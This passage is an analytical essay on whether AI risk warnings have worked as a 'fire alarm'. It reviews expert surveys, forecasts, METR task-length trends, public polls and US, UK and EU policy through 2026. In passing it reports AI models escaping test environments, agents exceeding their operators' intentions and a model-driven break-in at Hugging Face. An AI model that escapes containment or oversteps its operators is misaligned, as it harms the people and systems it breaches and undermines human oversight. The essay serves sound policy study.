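Surveys reach some of the people who did not sign the 2023 warnings, and repeating the same questions over several years shows whether opinion has changed. The results bear on three of Yudkowsky's predictions: that no sign of approaching AGI would win general agreement, that estimates would stay as uncertain as they were in 2017, and that any public panic would be over something trivial.

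### One question, two answers

Yudkowsky cited a survey by Katja Grace and four co-authors against expert confidence. In 2016 they collected answers from 352 researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was an even chance within 44 years. They asked a random group of the others about every occupation instead of every task, and the combined answer was an even chance within 121 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers could not estimate either date and had said what sounded respectable.

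In the comments under the essay, Scott suggested a more mundane cause of the gap. Respondents who got the occupations question had first given dates for four particular jobs, then named a job that machines would take over especially late and dated that too. Someone who has just predicted that machines won't replace surgeons for several decades will want to give a later date for "all occupations". Another commenter confirmed the order of the questions. Scott still thought the gap was strong evidence that the respondents had not spent five minutes on the subject beforehand, though he found it less extreme than Yudkowsky had made it sound.

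Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023 and found the gap each time (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In 2023 it was about 70 years. They say it may come from the series of questions about single jobs, or from the fact that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They do not know which of these matters, if either does.

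A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. In 2023 the researchers asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of machines doing every task to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. They asked the other half for the chance after set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first half put the 50 percent point 17 years away, and the second half put it 34 years away. This difference has nothing to do with surgeons or truck drivers, so Scott's objection weakens Yudkowsky's example but doesn't make the estimates reliable.

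### How the estimates moved

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

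Over six years that included AlphaGo's successors and GPT-3, the forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year, as Yudkowsky would have expected. It then moved by thirteen years in the fourteen months between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two public statements appeared. The later survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the shift.

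The second prediction allowed for shorter timelines, so the move to 2047 does not refute it. Agreement among researchers would count against it, but they did not come to agree. The 2023 forecast has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 forecast only because more people answered. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that some AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, including a tendency to act to gain power. No more than 55 percent of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

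A combined date can hide this disagreement. To produce 2047, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Suppose half of a group is certain that AGI will arrive by 2030 and the other half is certain that it won't arrive before 2100. The average probability reaches 50 percent in 2030 and stays there for seventy years. Someone who reads only the combined date would think the group expected AGI in 2030. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

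The 2023 shift in expert forecasts looks smaller when compared with earlier surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. That survey used an easier standard than the 2023 one, a machine that could do most human jobs about as well as a typical person, and a different mix of respondents. Even so, experts gave roughly the same date before AlphaGo as they did after GPT-4. Grace and colleagues also compared predictions from 2023 and 2016 for 18 narrower tasks and found that 15 had moved later.

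Researchers were also wrong about which tasks would be hard. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Three years later, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. As with chess and Go, people can now argue that mathematics was easier for machines than expected.

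### Private worry before the warnings

The most informative row in the table may be the median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, which never changes. The median researcher already put it at 5 percent in 2016, before the essay and seven years before the extinction statement. So a good part of what surprised people in 2023 was probably concern that researchers had held for years but reported only in a survey.

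The warnings don't seem to have raised researchers' estimates of the risk, at least at first. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. When Grace and colleagues asked more directly about extinction or permanent loss of human control, using three wordings, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability above 10 percent.

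In 2023, 68 percent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 percent chance to something like extinction. Researchers could also hold such a view and look down on people who voiced it. In the same survey, 55 percent thought that concern about future risks from AI was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. They may have meant the general public's concern, but a young researcher who put the risk at 10 percent would have good reason to keep her estimate to herself if her colleagues said such things.

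Grace and colleagues also described to respondents Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54 percent of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet on the whole they did not think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. Yudkowsky aimed his essay at people who reasoned this way.

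Researchers' opinion on the pace of AI research has probably changed since 2023. That year, 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic, 39 percent preferred faster progress and the rest chose the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions in the two surveys differ too much to tell how large any shift was. Grace ran another round of her own survey in 2024, but in October 2025 she still listed the results as coming soon.

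### Who answers

Only 17 percent of the researchers Grace's team contacted took the survey in 2022, and 15 percent in 2023. When Grace presented the results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly complained that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view.

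In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Only 15 percent of the researchers invited responded, so if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower chance, the share among all those invited could be as low as 0.58 × 0.15, or about 9 percent.

Nothing suggests that the truth is near this limit. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the team paid participants so that people with no special interest would answer too. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit at the questions on extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent.

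*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how a sample of worried volunteers would answer. People who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard University gave a median answer of 40 to 60 percent before it began. The question differed slightly from the one in Grace's survey and was asked more than two years later, but if people like these had dominated Grace's survey, its median probably would not have stayed at 5 percent.

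Another large survey differs from Grace's mainly in emphasis, although the two seem to contradict each other. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they are not. The team's response rate was 4 percent, lower than Grace's. But a person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something likelier. In Grace's survey, 86 percent thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. The difference in emphasis matters for a fire alarm because people act on the danger they are thinking about most.

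### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The students in the smoke experiment misread one another's calm. To find out whether AI researchers make the same mistake, a survey has to ask them both what they believe and what they think others believe. Julian Michael and colleagues did this in 2022, getting answers from 327 of the about 6,300 researchers who study how computers process language.

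The statement closest to AI risk was that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Months before ChatGPT's release, 36 percent of respondents agreed and 64 percent disagreed. That is a large minority for a claim that many in this technical field would have called science fiction, though respondents only had to consider such a catastrophe plausible, not likely.

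The researchers often misjudged each other's views. The clearest case was a statement that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed that nearly half of their colleagues agreed, but only 17 percent did. This was pluralistic ignorance, but in this case it made people overestimate their colleagues' faith in the technology, so doubters felt more alone than they were. If the same was true of views on AGI, a sceptic in 2022 might have felt as isolated as someone who was worried.

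In 2025 the London team complained in a report that researchers across the field hold a wide range of views, but that these are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). Some of those people run AI companies. An open letter headed by famous names could make the problem worse, because readers may mistake the signers' view for the field's.

The essay describes a researcher who thinks AGI is near and wrongly believes that colleagues would laugh at the idea. None of this evidence measures that mistaken belief, though the private 5 percent figure from 2016 and the anonymous signatures on the employees' letter of July 2026 are consistent with it.

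### Forecasters and the length of tasks

Experienced forecasters also disagree. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI specialists gave 3 percent, and people who study threats to humanity in general gave 4.75 percent. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also vary widely. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025, while formal models of AI progress have produced median dates from 2052 to some time after the year 3000.

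*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a newer panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question the same experts repeatedly. Its median member expects AI's effect by 2040 to be comparable to that of the most important technology of a century. But in 2025 the panel disagreed about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the panel gave an 81 percent chance, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the event they were forecasting happened within about a year.

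Measurements of AI might give better warning than opinions. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. In March 2025, the best models managed tasks of about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set, and METR estimated that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

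If the length of software task that models complete half the time kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a working year, about 2,000 hours, by the autumn of 2028. That 74-fold increase takes 6.2 doublings, or a little over 22 months. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate in early 2025, the same growth would take more than three and a half years.

This number is the best candidate so far for the alarm that Grace thought people could build. A respected body publishes it, and it moves steadily enough that anyone can predict where it will go next. It would also undermine Yudkowsky's second prediction if researchers knew what level corresponded to AGI.

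METR (2025) asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI reached certain levels of skill at AI research. It set up this pilot because people disagreed about what such measurements implied. Some thought that automated research would transform the economy, and others doubted it. A sceptic can accept every point on METR's curve and still argue that a year-long software project with checkable answers doesn't represent the full range of human intellectual work.

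The measurement is also weakest where people would most need it. METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Timing people is much slower and more expensive for a month-long task than for an hour-long one, and by the time they finish, the models have improved again. Much important work also has no answer that a computer can check. The trend could therefore become an agreed sign only if people soon chose a threshold and decided in advance what to do when it was reached. Without such an agreement, the 27-hour figure is one more ambiguous warning sign among the many that now exist.

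### What the public fears

In May 2023, before the extinction statement came out, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. That spring, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51 percent would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25 percent would oppose one.

Two and a half years later, 53 percent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico*. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In the same poll,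 48 percent chose to pause because AI was already good enough, and 31 percent chose to carry on for the benefits.

These polls used different questions, so small differences between their results mean nothing. But support for a pause was about one half in both 2023 and 2026. During those years, AI went from a chatbot that made things up to systems that prove famous theorems, and several rounds of warnings made the news. Either the public formed its opinion very early, or half of Americans will say yes to a pause on a technology that makes them uneasy, whatever they have heard about it.

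CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

Public First found that 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI. About half of all respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

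A poll about AI prompts people to think about AI, so it is harder to tell how much this worry matters to them compared with other worries. In the October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. People do not seem to rank human extinction above losing their own jobs, and a politician could satisfy many of them with a law about jobs.

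Some critics of the 2023 statements feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or jobs. In every group, people worried more about the immediate harms. The experiments don't support the idea that concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. However, participants read only a few headlines once, which is far less exposure than years of news, and a parliament may find it harder to attend to both issues than a person does to worry about both.

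SmarterArticles focuses more on how little people acted on their stated beliefs. In the 2025 YouGov poll, 85 percent of those who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful. Someone could read that a senior safety researcher put the odds of human extinction within a decade above one in ten, then ask a chatbot to draft an email within the hour. This is less irrational than it sounds, because one person giving up chatbots would not change the risk. Still, it resembles the behavior in the room at Brown University, where most people stayed beside a calm companion while the alarm rang.

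Foreign policy professionals are also pessimistic about government action. When CFR, an American think tank, asked 350 of them about the world in 2035, only 5 percent expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

This makes it hard to judge Yudkowsky's prediction that people would panic by coincidence over minor dangers. Most Americans now say they see some risk of the gravest danger, but people who keep using a product every day are not panicking. Whether coincidence played a part depends on why the public listened when it did.

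### Why Coxon's warning travelled so far

Jan Leike, who helped lead safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the reach of Leike's post, which had 6.1 million views, with that of later ones. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that the world was in peril, and his warning reached about a million people in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days that September, though he was younger and less senior than Leike.

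View counts are a crude measure, and a long thread gets more views than a single post. But one of the later posts in Coxon's thread had 24.1 million views on its own when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it, four times as many as Leike's.

One of Lichtenberg's two explanations is that Americans had turned against the data centres that run AI. In three separate trackers, opposition first became a majority in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of people in one survey worried about higher electricity bills, and at least 71 percent in others opposed a data centre in their area, which made data centres less welcome than nuclear plants. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. Hinton had no such audience in 2023, Leike had hardly any, and Sharma spoke just as opinion was turning.

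If this is right, Yudkowsky was also partly right about the public. People who were angry about electricity bills, a much smaller danger than extinction, happened to be ready to believe bad things about AI companies when Coxon spoke. The timing fits, but Lichtenberg has no evidence that the people worried about their bills are the ones who shared the posts.

His other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a belief that spreads because each repetition makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Unlike in the preference cascades that Kuran described earlier, where people reveal what they already think, people in an availability cascade change their minds. They can do so without learning anything new, though the claim may still be true.

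Lichtenberg also mentions information cascades, in which people reasonably copy others. Suppose a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private clue that is right two times in three. People give their opinions in turn. If the first two both call the rumour true, a third whose clue suggests it is false should still agree with them, because two clues outweigh one, and so should everyone after. A hundred people may then agree because of only two clues, and in one such case out of five both clues were wrong.

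By this reasoning, 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right. Agreement from colleagues such as Hubinger is stronger evidence, because they worked at the same company and had their own clues.

The polls don't look much like an availability cascade. If repetition had created the belief, far more people should have feared extinction after Coxon's posts than before. In October 2025, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In September 2026, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, which is a lower bar. Coxon seems to have reached people who were already uneasy and made the subject harder for politicians and newspapers to ignore.

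Lichtenberg mentions another, simpler explanation only in passing. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, AI models broke out of their test environments and more than a thousand employees signed a letter. A warning is easier to believe after an incident that resembles it. Three resignations are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

### Whether alarm wears out

In 2023 some people who shared the signers' concern thought the warnings had succeeded too soon. One of them argued in an online discussion that if dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, the public would by 2028 have seen years of useful products and some ordinary harms but no extinction, and the fuss of 2023 would look silly. Experts who had staked their reputations on the warnings would be ignored the second time, just as the real danger approached. The writer wanted warnings to stress that nobody knew the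 date, and advised against celebrating victory in a debate that could be lost again within five years.

Others replied that AI would keep improving in public, so people in 2033 would see the warnings of 2023 as early rather than false. The answer was that improvement might reassure people if they mostly noticed better products. A third person pointed out that concern about COVID-19 had dropped faster than the danger.

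Concern has lasted so far. Half of Americans still favour a pause, most see some risk to humanity, and researchers seem keener on a slowdown than they were in 2023. But the worry was that concern would fade if progress were slow, and progress has been fast. Every few months a new system or incident has renewed the concern, so the public has not yet had to sustain it through a long quiet period. If METR's trend flattened for several years, that would test whether concern lasts, and the early dates some people gave in 2023 would still be on record.

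## What governments did

Laws and orders show what officials were willing to do about AI, beyond what people tell pollsters. If the warnings of 2023 had worked as a fire alarm, governments would have openly treated AGI as close, which would have contradicted Yudkowsky's first prediction. His fifth prediction, that people who say "later" will keep saying it, was about individuals, but it also fits governments that promise rules for AI and then postpone them.

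### The first measures

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, along with an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter. Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest worry. Congress passed no licensing law.

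In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have both staff and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

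Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October, required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, to tell the Commerce Department how it was protecting the model and what its safety tests had found. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The company could release the model whatever the tests found. Most of the order instructed federal agencies on other subjects, such as civil rights and visas, but its definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human control through deception, a worry that had come from alignment research.

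The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China and the United States both signed it, but no country promised to restrict any model. The governments agreed to meet again and to support a scientific report, led by Bengio, on AI risks. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes that week. The institutes' staff could test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, but only if its developer let them.

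The European Union's AI Act was the only one of these measures that carried large fines for developers. It became law in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect a year later. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the European Commission could impose them from August 2026.

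### Warnings or ChatGPT?

All of this followed both ChatGPT and the warnings, so the order of events alone can't show which prompted governments to act. The European rules began before either, when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The version that national ministers agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, already dealt with general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then led the European Parliament to write stricter rules for such models. After the pause letter, twelve members of the Parliament called for a world summit on AI. They agreed with the letter's main message but found some of its claims alarmist.

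Britain provides better evidence that the warnings mattered. On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the government published a policy paper that proposed no new AI law and mentioned existential risk from AGI only in passing, as an example of an improbable danger. Ten weeks later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit. The pause letter's publicity, Hinton's departure from Google, a meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the extinction statement all came between the two. Policy papers take months to write, so this one may not have reflected what ministers thought by late March. But Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech in October, as Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had in September.

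Sunak's speech also shows how far the statement was from a fire alarm. He repeated the warning in public but told listeners not to lose sleep over the risk, because there was a real debate and "some experts think it will never happen at all". He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

AI risk became easier to raise in Washington. On 30 March 2023, a reporter at a White House briefing quoted Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped, and people in the room laughed. Seven months later, President Biden signed an executive order that covered loss of human control. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that fake images of Biden and cloned voices had impressed and alarmed the president. Reed said Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, which gave him more to worry about. Yudkowsky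 had imagined a Hollywood film triggering a panic, but this film played a small part in a fairly sober order.

ChatGPT probably put AI on governments' agendas, and the warnings then made catastrophe an acceptable topic. By the end of 2023, some observers expected governments to regulate AI substantially without further pressure.

### What lasted

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He could end its reporting requirement on his own because Congress had never made it law.

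In February 2025, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Britain said, among other reasons, that the text did not adequately address national security.

The British and American safety institutes have continued testing, but with narrower jobs and without "safety" in their names. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work to concentrate on crime and national security. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their international network also dropped "safety" and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *Artificial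 Intelligence* (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister's written answer.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut their models down. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't let officials block a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

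In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation. But that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the following spring the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to *Government control of AI has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to sixteen months. The proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that EU member states had failed to agree on changes and would resume talks the next month.

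Britain comes closest to Yudkowsky's fifth prediction. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and its government repeated the aim that July. More than two years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed powers that the law still lacked, including any statutory power to obtain access to a model and any power to stop a dangerous one.

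### The White House and model releases in 2026

The Trump administration had dismissed most calls for regulation, but in spring 2026 it began to influence which models companies released, and to whom. It asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model that was very good at hacking. Officials were reportedly worried that the wrong people would use it, and that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve both the government and new customers. Transformer pointed out that the White House had no legal authority to block a release and no set threshold for when to block one. Anthropic could have refused, but it would have risked worsening its already poor relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

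An executive order in June made the arrangement more regular by asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) described this as a sharp change of position. But the scheme is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no power to approve or block a launch.

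The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress had already attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". An alarm has to be public to create common knowledge. Under a secret framework, officials and a few companies may know that a model has crossed some line without anyone else knowing.

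The administration's change of course is evidence against the fifth prediction, since officials who had said that government should stay out of the way changed their minds after an advance in AI. It is only weak evidence against the first, because the officials were reacting to a model that could find security flaws. They could test for that danger and worry about it without believing AGI was near.

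### After Coxon's resignation

Coxon's warning got a quick response from politicians in both American parties. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, had called the risk "scary as hell". Cruz then joined Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican John Thune in backing a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create catastrophic risks, such as by helping with biological weapons. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) attributes the response partly to Evan Hubinger's support for Coxon, since lawmakers could not easily dismiss an alignment lead who still worked at Anthropic.

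A bill is weak evidence of action, however. According to The News International, one recent Congress considered more than 150 AI bills and passed none. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, held private forums on AI from 2023 that drew more than 60 senators and produced a framework but no law. Some bills may not be meant to pass. In the spring, Cruz had introduced a bill on chatbots and children, and people on both sides of the AI safety debate told Transformer that they did not expect it to reach a vote.

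Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The act is still a proposal. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again asked for a pause, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

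Sanders's position still carries political risk. Two Chinese scientists spoke by video link at an event he held that spring on the existential risks of AI, and Republicans attacked him for inviting them. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that President Trump has mostly dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

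The summer's incidents had worried ministers in London before Coxon's post spread. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described AI agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one case reported by the AI Security Institute itself. He also cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Coxon cannot have prompted this statement, but he did influence what other politicians asked for. A former Treasury minister soon called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

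More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chairman of the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, another minister, asked about international rules for superintelligence, said that existing regulators oversee most AI in Britain at the point of use. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

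By 30 November Burnham was using stronger language. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI. Other governments could support that principle, but it would not by itself give British officials the powers the committee found missing.

The table separates the laws from the promises and proposals.

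| Measure | What it requires or would require | Does it bind companies? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments, 2023 | Test models before release | No | A promise |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Report on models above 10²⁶ operations | It did | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Cooperate on understanding the risks | No | A joint statement |
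| EU AI Act, 2024 | Assess and reduce serious risks | Yes | Law |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Take precautions and be able to shut models down | It would have | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Yes | Law |
| US order of June 2026 | Offer the government up to 30 days to assess models | No | In force, voluntary |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune bill, 2026 | Pass safety tests if regulators demand them | It would | Proposal |
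| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Stop building superintelligence | It would | Proposal |
| Sobel's UK ban, 2026 | Stop building superintelligence | It would | Proposal, which the government opposes |

Both laws in force require developers to look for dangers and report some of them to officials. Neither law depends on lawmakers agreeing that AGI is near. Sanders and Trump have had much the same evidence, yet Sanders has called AI a national emergency and Trump has mostly dismissed the concern, so the first prediction holds on its strict reading. The fifth prediction has a mixed record, since Cruz and the White House acted while Britain has gone more than two years without committing to a course of action.

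### An alarm set at 10²⁶ operations

Biden's order contained something close to the purpose-built alarm that Grace had suggested. It required a report to the government when training a model took more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take nearly four months to reach that threshold.

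Operations were a sensible thing to count because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and officials can check it against chips and electricity bills. In 2023, more computation also usually meant a more capable model. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold was about five times higher and would cover the next generation of models. The first released model above the threshold, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, was xAI's Grok 3, which came out four weeks after Trump rescinded the order. But the order also covered planned models, so companies may have filed reports that never became public.

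Three years later, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations looks too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, attributes this to better training methods, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. However, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) thought that Anthropic's largest models had probably exceeded the threshold.

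So even if Biden's compute threshold had still been in force in 2026, a company could have released several of the world's best models without reaching it. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, 10²⁶ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said relying on the threshold alone had left one of the summer's most serious incidents outside regulation. The incident was a break-in by OpenAI's models that targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, Ana Maria Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

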